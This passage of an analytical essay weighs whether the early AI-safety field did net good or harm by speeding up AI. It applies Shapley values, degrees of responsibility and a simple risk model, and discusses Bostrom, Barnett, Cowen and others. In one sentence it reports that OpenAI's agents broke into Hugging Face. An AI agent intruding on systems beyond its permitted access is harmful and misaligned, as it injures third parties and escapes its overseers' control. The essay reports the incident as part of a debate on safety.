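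Ngo's two safety-minded teams, each ready to build the same product when no one else was, are like the two killers. If a company with no ties to the early field was also ready, the smallest group that could have prevented the product by holding back has three members, so the two teams could not have prevented it alone. The early field then had no impact on whether the product appeared. But on Parfit's view its members could still have acted wrongly, because they belonged to a group that together did harm.

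Parfit admits that his definition needs more work when there is no single smallest group. The second version of the lab example has this problem, because the funder could have prevented the speed-up alone and so could the researchers, which makes each a smallest group of one. Read literally, the definition leaves out the advocates, which seems too lenient if their argument helped persuade the founders.

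### Averaging over every order

A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the contributors could join. In the first version of the lab example, the three parties can join in six orders. The first two to join add nothing, and the last adds the full 12 months. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 12 × 2/6, or four months.

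The second version has four causes and 24 possible orders. The advocates' argument adds 12 months only when it comes after the funder and the researchers but before the fear of a rival, which happens in two of the 24 orders. The advocates' share is therefore 12 × 2/24, or one month, and the fear of a rival gets one month by the same calculation. The funder and the researchers split the remaining ten months equally.

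The table compares the methods for the second version. Its last column uses the degree of responsibility, a measure from computer science based on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause.

| Cause | Counterfactual impact | Equal share | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 12 months | 3 months | 5 months | 1 |
| Researchers | 12 months | 3 months | 5 months | 1 |
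| Advocates' argument | 0 months | 3 months | 1 month | 1/2 |
| Fear of a rival | 0 months | 3 months | 1 month | 1/2 |

Unlike an equal split, the Shapley value accounts for the founders needing only one of the two motives. Its other advantages are that the shares always add up to the total, contributors who play the same part get the same share, anyone who adds nothing gets nothing, and nobody can claim more by arriving last. Sempere recommends the method to effective altruists, though he describes his attitude as "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

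In one of his examples, ten people each copy OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and release it freely, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway. If the damage is ten million units, each person's Shapley value is a loss of one million. That seems fairer than holding none of them responsible.

The Shapley value also helps when people are still choosing what to do. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. They can fund a joint project that needs all $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If both give to the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, so both may prefer it even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, which correctly favours the separate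 projects.

This advice fails if Bob has already paid. Alice can now produce 15 units by completing the joint project, or 10 by funding something else. If she counts only her 7.5-unit share of the joint project, she will fund the other one and produce less. Toby Ord raised this objection to Sempere's post, and a commenter on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* agrees that Shapley values give the wrong answer when other people's decisions are "already set in stone". The natural fix is to treat Bob's payment as part of Alice's circumstances and share credit only among people whose choices are still open. The post's writer replies that large funders can rarely treat others' choices as fixed, because other funders watch what they do and adjust.

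A positive Shapley value doesn't mean that everyone should take part, even when they are all still deciding. The same commenter supposes that each vaccine team costs two units, and that success is worth eight however many teams achieve it. The total expected net benefit is two units with either one or two teams, but only one unit with three. Each of the three teams would still have a Shapley value of a third of a unit, so all three might go ahead. Someone replied that a positive value only means that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should compare it with their other options. But if the teams share a goal, they can agree on how many of them should try.

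### How the choice of parties changes the shares

Shapley values also depend on how one divides the world into contributors. In the first version of the lab example, suppose someone splits the researchers into founders and engineers and treats both as necessary. Each of the four parties would then get three months, so the advocates' share would fall by a month even though nobody had behaved differently. With 100 necessary parties, including chipmakers and electricity companies, each would get less than four days.

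Sempere shows the same effect in an invented vaccination campaign. A charity sends reminders that lead another 500,000 people to use a government's clinics. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of those people if the government counts as one party, but for about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

This is a serious problem for the early field, because some of its members were donors and researchers as well as advocates. Suppose the funder in the first version belongs to the field. If the funder and the advocates count separately, the field gets eight of the 12 months. If they count as one party, it gets six, because the field and the researchers are now two parties that need each other. No obvious fact about the lab makes one grouping correct.

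Replaceable workers get small shares too. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job worth 100 units and three equally qualified applicants with nothing else to do. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is about eight, because any of the three could fill the job. By the same reasoning, a lab with many suitable applicants for an engineering job is responsible for nearly all of what the new engineer does. This helps explain why founders and donors matter more to the critics' case than ordinary recruits.

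### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that does not divide the total. A cause's degree of responsibility for a result is

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that cause. If the result already depends on it, k is zero and the degree is 1. Something that is not a cause has a degree of zero.

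Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters for the winner could have changed the result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

In the second version of the lab example, the advocates become decisive after one change, the removal of the founders' fear of the rival, so their degree of responsibility is 1/2. This doesn't mean that they caused six of the 12 months, because the degrees don't have to add up to 1. Those in the table add up to three, and a dozen necessary parties would each have a degree of 1. The measure is useful for distinguishing a cause with one backup from a cause with 500, but it can't be used to calculate lost time.

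The degree also depends on how one describes the events. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a simple model that records only the throws and the broken bottle, each throw has a degree of 1/2. In a more detailed model that also records which rock hits, Billy's throw is not a cause and gets 0. Suzy's throw gets 1 if one may imagine her not throwing and Billy's rock still missing. If that seems unreasonable because Billy never misses, her throw gets 1/2 again.

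The same ambiguity affects a lab's founding. If its founders acted on two motives at once, the motives are like two rocks that hit together. If they acted on the first and would have discovered the second only later, the second is like Billy's rock, which arrives too late. Altman and Musk's 2015 emails mention both Google and the danger of AI, so the simpler model, which assigns 1/2 to each motive, seems closer, assuming that either motive would have been enough.

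Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, also considers what is normal, because people tend to pick out unusual events as causes. This tendency may influence the debate about the early field. Buying chips and hiring programmers is normal for a technology company, but starting one because AI might end the world is strange, so the warnings are easy to notice. Their strangeness does not show that they sped up AI by more months than the chips did.

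### How many causes can have a large effect?

Christiano responded to Habryka's $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT by listing other influences on AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising effectiveness of the Transformer. He wrote that these influences together should explain 100% of the variance in that investment, not 100,000%.

Christiano's objection is a sensible check on anyone who keeps finding decisive causes, but he later corrected how he had applied it. Variance measures how widely a quantity varies around its average. It is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical departure from the average. The variances of independent causes add up, but the sizes of their effects do not.

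Suppose 100 independent causes can each raise or lower investment by $10 billion. Each has a variance of 10², or 100, so together they have a variance of 10,000. Total investment therefore typically varies by the square root of that, or $100 billion. This is less than the $1,000 billion sum of the effects because in most years some causes push investment up and others push it down. Each cause explains only 1% of the variance, although its $10 billion effect is 10% of the typical variation.

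Habryka's $10 billion figure was therefore easier to reconcile with other large causes than Christiano had first suggested. Habryka agreed that he had also been thinking about the calculation slightly wrongly. The correction makes his figure possible but isn't evidence that it is right.

The same check works for dates. If powerful AI could easily have arrived ten years earlier or later than expected, there is room for 100 independent events that each moved it by a year in either direction, because their effects partly cancel. So it isn't absurd to say that one lab brought AI forward by a year, even if many other events mattered as much. But if someone claims that 20 independent events each brought AI forward by a year, those effects all go in the same direction and add up to 20 years.

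The causes in this history were rarely independent. OpenAI had to exist before it could release ChatGPT, so its founding and the release can't count as independent events. Variance also measures only what changed, so it can miss a steady cause. If chip prices fell at the same rate every year, the decline would explain almost none of the variation in investment around its trend, even though the trend might have been much lower without it.

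### The rule of equal scope

Any method of sharing credit and blame must treat the early field's harms and benefits alike. Suppose the labs' acceleration of AI raised the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points and safety capacity lowered it by five, for a net reduction of one point. If the early field deserves a quarter of the responsibility for both, it added one point and removed 1.25, for a net reduction of 0.25 points.

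More generally, if B is the benefit, H the harm and s the share, then

sB − sH = s(B − H)

If the early field is assigned a single share of the credit and blame for the whole history, that share is a positive number, so it scales the net effect but cannot turn a net harm into a net benefit. Two people who disagree only about the size of that share have no reason to disagree about whether the early field helped.

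Counting one side more broadly than the other can change the verdict. A critic might include all four points of harm from the labs but count only the safety organisations that early advocates founded themselves. If those organisations removed two points, the field would appear to have raised the risk by two points. A defender could instead include every government institute and future donation but count only DeepMind's introduction to Thiel as harm. Habryka's March 2026 reply to the critics rested on the same rule.

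Equal scope means tracing harms and benefits through the same kinds of steps. A critic who traces harm from an essay to a reader, then to a lab and a more capable model, should also trace benefit from an essay to a reader, then to a testing group and a safer model.

The rule also covers what people would have done instead. Sempere discusses a case in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets and attracts another $400,000 from the Gates Foundation. If the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent its money on something half as valuable, the Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2 million, not $1.4 million. Similarly, a donor whom the early field persuaded to fund AI safety would have done some good elsewhere. An engineer who joined OpenAI because of the field's ideas might otherwise have sped up AI at Google, so a critic who reduces the field's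 credit for the donor has to reduce its blame for the engineer in the same way.

Equal scope does not require equal shares. Suppose that four points of harm required the field and three other parties, all four of them, while three points of benefit required both the field and one donor. The field's Shapley value is one point of the harm and 1.5 points of the benefit, which looks like a net reduction in risk of half a point. But without the field, neither the harm nor the benefit would have occurred, and the world would have been one point safer.

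Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows whether the early field made the world safer. A verdict on the field should therefore use counterfactual impact and treat the whole field as one agent. Shapley values are better for tasks such as comparing one donor's contribution with one researcher's. As this example shows, adding up Shapley values to judge the field can make a net harm look like a net benefit.

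### Impact and moral blame

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that person should have expected before acting, averaged over what they thought might happen.

Chockler and Halpern's "Responsibility and Blame" gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one marksman has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets.

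If an early writer on AI risk thought an essay had a 5% chance of being decisive in starting a dangerous lab, the writer's degree of blame would be 0.05, even if the essay turned out to be decisive. Someone who co-founded a lab in 2015 and was nearly certain that it would speed up AI would have a degree of blame close to 1, or close to 1/2 if they also knew that a rival was ready to do the same.

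People may also be to blame for what they should have known. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects is blameless if judged only by what he knew, but a court may find that he should have read about them. Critics of the early field would need to show that its members could have learned at the time that their warnings might attract people who wanted to build AI. That is easier to show for the years after DeepMind's founding than for the years before it.

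A small chance of harm may matter a lot if the harm is large enough. Parfit says a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Early advocates thought AI might kill everyone, so by their own standards even a 1% chance of hastening that outcome deserved serious thought. By the same reasoning, a small chance of preventing it was valuable too, which gave them a strong motive to speak.

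Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left intentions and alternatives out of the degree of blame. They note that President Truman was undoubtedly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that a moral judgement also has to consider what else he could have done. Founders who believed a careless company would otherwise build AI first had a better excuse than founders who mainly wanted to get rich. But if their labs each sped AI up by 12 months, the world lost the same amount of time in each case.

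## Which assumptions change the verdict?

People who accept most of the same history can still reach opposite verdicts on the early field, and a small model shows why:

net change in risk = a × h − c

Here a is the number of years by which the field brought powerful AI forward, h is the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, that each lost year adds, and c is the risk, also in percentage points, that the added safety capacity removes. A positive result means the field made a catastrophe more likely. As in the discussion of credit and blame, the model treats the whole field as one agent.

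Losing a year adds more risk when more people would have worked in it. So c should be the risk that the extra people would have removed if AI had arrived on its original date, and h should be the risk added by each lost year in a world that has those people. Take the earlier example of 1,000 researchers instead of 400, with ten years left, k at 0.5, and the smaller group removing one point of risk a year. Then c is 5.8 points and h is 1.6. Losing two years adds 3.2 points of risk, so the field still lowers risk by 2.6 points overall.

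### Varying one input at a time

The inputs below are illustrations, not estimates. In the favourable case, ordinary companies would soon have built the same systems, and the field's recruits did valuable work. In the unfavourable case, nobody else was close to building them, each extra year before they arrived was very valuable, and most of the safety capacity would have appeared anyway. The middle case is deliberately close to break-even, so changing any one input can switch the result between net good and net harm.

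| Case | Years of acceleration (a) | Points added per lost year (h) | Points removed by capacity (c) | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | +0.25 |
| Unfavourable | 3 | 4 | 1 | +11 |
| Middle, shorter acceleration | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.25 |
| Middle, longer acceleration | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | +2.5 |
| Middle, cheaper years | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
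| Middle, costlier years | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | +4 |
| Middle, more capacity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.75 |
| Middle, less capacity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | +1.25 |

The risk per lost year, h, affects the result most. Moving it from its low to its high value changes the result by 4.5 points, compared with 3.75 for acceleration and two for capacity. This ranking depends on the ranges in the table, but published guesses about h vary even more, from 0.1 to five points. At 0.1 points, a four-year acceleration adds only 0.4 points of risk, which a modest amount of useful safety work would outweigh. At five points, one lost year adds more risk than the capacity in any row of the table can remove.

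The field did net harm if the acceleration it caused, a, is larger than the break-even value, c/h. That value is three years in the favourable case, 16 months in the middle case and three months in the unfavourable one. The favourable case assumes that the field accelerated AI by six months. The history of deep learning suggested a total speed-up of one to four years, so for this assumption to hold, much of that speed-up would need to have had other causes.

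### How far people can move the date

Estimates of how much field-building sped up AI depend on what someone thinks drives technology. One view is that progress follows fundamentals such as chip prices, available data and the profits companies expect. Hans Moravec's forecast, based on hardware prices, fits this view. Another view is that chance events matter more. For example, a few people at OpenAI decided to use a whole supercomputer for one model, and a different decision might have delayed large language models by years.

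Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the first view some support. He expects the time until AGI to depend largely on technical difficulty and on investment decisions, which are currently driven by intense competition. This is a good reason to doubt that one person can change the date much in 2026, but a weaker reason to doubt it for 2010 or 2015, because critics say the early field helped create that competition.

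Someone who believes in fundamentals should lower c as well as a. If Google would have built GPT-3 anyway because the hardware was cheap enough, governments might also have set up testing institutes once the models were alarming enough. Likewise, someone who thinks a handful of founders changed the history of AI has less reason to dismiss the influence of the few people who started the first groups to test models for deception. A critic who attributes the labs' progress to chance and the growth of safety work to fundamentals needs a separate argument for treating them differently, as does a defender who does the reverse.

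### Harder alignment does not always change the sign

Informed people disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on why they disagree about superintelligence, quotes Yoshua Bengio's estimate of about a 20% chance of catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people working on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

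These estimates limit how much harm someone can attribute to the field. A person who puts today's risk at 5% can't also believe that the field raised it by 11 points, because the risk without the field would then have been below zero. The unfavourable case therefore requires believing that today's risk is at least 11%.

Within that limit, beliefs about how well safety research works affect the size of the result more than its sign. If research is twice as effective, losing a year does twice as much harm, but the field's recruits also achieve twice as much. Doubling both h and c in the middle case changes the result from +0.25 to +0.5. The sign changes only if the ratio of h to c changes. For example, if alignment needs a long series of steps that extra people can't shorten, h stays high while c falls.

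Research can matter very little under both very pessimistic and very optimistic views. Yudkowsky thinks researchers are nowhere near a solution, so he would put c close to zero. He can still think that lost years matter, because people could use them to agree on a global ban, for example, so for him almost any acceleration is a net harm. An optimist who expects companies to make AI safe in the ordinary course of business would put both h and c near zero and conclude that the early field made little difference to the risk.

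### Does safety come from research, use or institutions?

Matthew Barnett, an economist who favours faster AI, thinks safety comes mostly from use. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because many people used them and engineers fixed the faults that came to light. In his view, stopping development would mostly interrupt that process. If he is right, h is close to zero, and much of the theoretical work done before capable models existed had little value.

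Barnett also wrote that he saw no evidence that current models were only pretending to behave well. Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident doesn't show that the models had been hiding their aims, and OpenAI did learn from it, which fits Barnett's account of how safety improves. But learning from accidents works only if people survive the first serious one. One reader of his essay pointed out that society finds it harder to adapt to a technology that changes very quickly. So even if people learn the most about safety by using AI, faster progress can leave them less time to learn from each problem.

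Tyler Cowen makes a related point about money and attention in the post where he reprinted Habryka and Pace's regrets: "No progress, no real interest in safety issues" (Marginal Revolution). If that is true, a critic can't assume away the acceleration and keep all the safety capacity, because some of that capacity arose only in response to better models. Cowen is probably right about most of the government attention and much of the recent funding, but he is wrong about the first researchers, who worked on the problem for years before there was much progress to react to.

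Others expect safety to depend on how well institutions work when powerful AI arrives. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, blames the early field for accelerating AI more than almost anyone, but denies that slower progress would help. He argues that American government has become less competent over time, so a delay of five or ten years would leave a less competent government making the decisions. If h, the change in risk per year of acceleration, is negative, a long acceleration counts in the field's favour. For example, if the field brought powerful AI forward by three years, each year lowered the risk by half a point, and added safety capacity removed another point, the risk would fall by 2.5 points.

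His evidence for decline is mainly his own ranking of past presidents, and he doesn't explain why such a decline should outweigh the safety research done in the same years. He also makes a more cautious and stronger argument that institutions improve and decay in cycles and nobody knows when AGI will come, so an arbitrary delay is as likely to land in a bad period as a good one. That would make the institutional part of h zero on average, but leave the part due to research unchanged.

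The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects institutions to make good use of extra time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July 2026 delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready. It also proposed more openness at the labs and spreading power across more companies and countries.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* suggests that a delay can help up to a point and then hurt. The two researchers who valued a future without an AI takeover more highly if advanced AI arrived in 2035 than in 2027 gave it a lower value if AI arrived in 2045. One put the 2045 value almost half below the 2035 value, and the other put it more than a third below, mainly because a later date would increase the influence of authoritarian countries, especially China. They also warned that a slightly different model, or the same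 exercise on another day, could easily have favoured the earliest date.

Every year of waiting also exposes people to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is a large part of it, and to raise it if other dangers dominate. So h should be the safety gained in a year minus the other risks people run in that year.

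### When faster AI counts as a benefit

So far the model has counted only risk. Someone who welcomes faster AI will also count what people gain from having it sooner. Let b be the number of percentage points of risk that a person would accept in exchange for powerful AI arriving a year earlier. Then

net harm = a × (h − b) − c

If b is larger than h, acceleration is no cost at all.

Cowen argued for welcoming AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He wrote that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would do, so nobody can predict what AI will do, and every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He thought the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending, so people would face radical uncertainty with or without AI and may as well have its benefits. He also wanted the United States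 to keep its lead, and saw no prospect of an international agreement to wait. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that being uncertain about a danger is no reason to treat it as safe. Alexander put the risk at 33%, so he thought AI would probably turn out fine but still considered the danger serious. Cowen also can't know that the benefits will be larger if, as he argues, nobody can foresee the effects of AI. Nor does the end of a stable period show that powerful AI is better in 2030 than in 2033. Cowen's worry about who leads in AI is more persuasive, and Forethought's researchers share it.

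Cowen has since described fairly modest benefits. According to a talk summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise growth only from about 2% to 2.5% a year because of human bottlenecks. If so, getting AI a year sooner makes people about 0.5% richer in every later year, which over 40 years adds up to about 20% of one year's income. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the value American policymakers put on a life to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's income per person. Together, these figures imply that b is only about 0.2 points, leaving aside any improvement in health.

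Bostrom's argument is about health. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that people would live for about 1,400 years on average. Compared with never building it, people alive today would gain expected years of life unless the chance of annihilation were above 97%. But few critics of the early field want AI never to arrive, so his model of when to launch it is more relevant. It follows from that model that another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than

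b = m₀(1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the chance of catastrophe at that point, m₀ is today's yearly chance of dying, which he sets at 1 in 40, and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If p is 20%, b is 1.9 points. If p is 50%, b is 1.2 points, because a launch is less likely to save anyone. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under the model is about nine years for a starting risk of 50% and eight months for 20%. At 10%, it is best not to wait at all.

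The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people (1 in 40) die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Bostrom chose his figure to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, which makes too many of the deaths happen early. With the real death rate, b falls to about 0.5 points when p is 20%. But this simplest version of the model also leaves out factors that would raise b, such as a better quality of life after a successful launch and extra concern for the old, the sick and the poor. Bostrom considers these elsewhere in the paper.

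Barnett would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one, so his b is between 0.1 and ten. He says nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during that decade, although Bostrom's daily figure gives about 620 million.

### The reply on behalf of future generations

Those who give most weight to future generations think b is tiny. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so losing that future would be much worse than a year of deaths from disease. One forum participant with this view would keep delaying AI until another year of delay reduced risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 points. They guessed that someone who cares only about people alive today, and values each extra century of life less than the last, should stop delaying at about one point.

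The table applies these values of b to the middle case.

| View | b, in points per year | Net harm in the middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Most weight on future generations | 0.01 to 0.1 | +0.2 to +0.1 |
| Cowen's growth estimate with Jones's value of a life | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| People alive today, at the real death rate and 20% risk | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bostrom's simplest timing model at 20% risk | 1.9 | −2.6 |
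| Barnett's two examples | 0.1 to 10 | +0.1 to −14.75 |

The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom had left out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work did much to make them a central concern. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also objects that most people would not accept a large risk of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000, and that Bostrom never asks whether the world's population would consent to the gamble. He is especially alarmed that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour launching immediately at a 95% risk of doom. In the simplest timing model, that happens only if safety research makes almost no progress, so that waiting gains nothing.

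In the preface to the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse the timing question from the standpoint of existential risk too, but set this aside because the text was already long. A reply in the discussion below, apparently by him, defends counting only existing people as one part of a fuller moral view. That is reasonable, but it makes his result only a partial answer to whether AI came too soon.

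Barnett thinks the argument from future generations fails for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth with no intelligent life, whereas AI systems that killed everyone could build their own civilisation. He would still call that a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but not the loss of everything that might have come after them. His argument works only if the AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. Someone who expects the AIs to have no conscious experience, or to pursue goals nobody would care about, will still think nearly everything would be lost.

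The philosopher David Thorstad makes another objection to the same argument. As *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* explains, cutting today's risk has enormous value only if humanity becomes very safe soon afterwards. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to survive only about four more, so preventing one catastrophe would protect a few centuries, not millions of years. Protecting those centuries would still raise b for people who care about future generations, but probably not to Bostrom's level. Thorstad's objection also matters less to those who think a well-behaved superintelligence would remove most other dangers.

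### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements concern facts that researchers could investigate, and others would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Disagreement | Input it changes | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| How soon an ordinary company would have bet on scale | a | Internal plans and budgets at Google, Microsoft and Baidu from 2018 to 2021 |
| How many safety researchers would have joined anyway | c | Following up applicants whom training programmes accepted or rejected at random |
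| Whether extra people can replace lost years | c and h | Experiments that give larger and larger groups the same problem |
| Whether research or use makes AI safer | c and h | Records of which faults labs found before release and which afterwards |
| Whether governments would use extra time well | h | What governments do with the warnings and delays of 2026 |
| How soon powerful AI would save lives | b | Drug approvals and death rates as AI spreads through medicine |
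| How much future generations count | b | No evidence, since this is a matter of value |
| Whether an AI civilisation could replace a human one | b | Partly research on whether AI systems have experiences, but mostly values |

The evidence on a could improve fastest, because Google probably has records, comparable to the OpenAI emails, that would show whether its managers had considered a model like GPT-3 and why they hadn't built one. The evidence on h will improve least, because nobody can rerun history with an extra year.

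Values matter most when the facts put the result near break-even. In the favourable case, the field did good even for someone who sees no benefit in faster AI. In the unfavourable case, it did good only if b, the benefit of faster AI, is above about 3.7 points a year, nearly twice what Bostrom's simplest timing model gives at a 20% risk. Two people who agreed on inputs this extreme could disagree about how much future generations count and still reach the same verdict.
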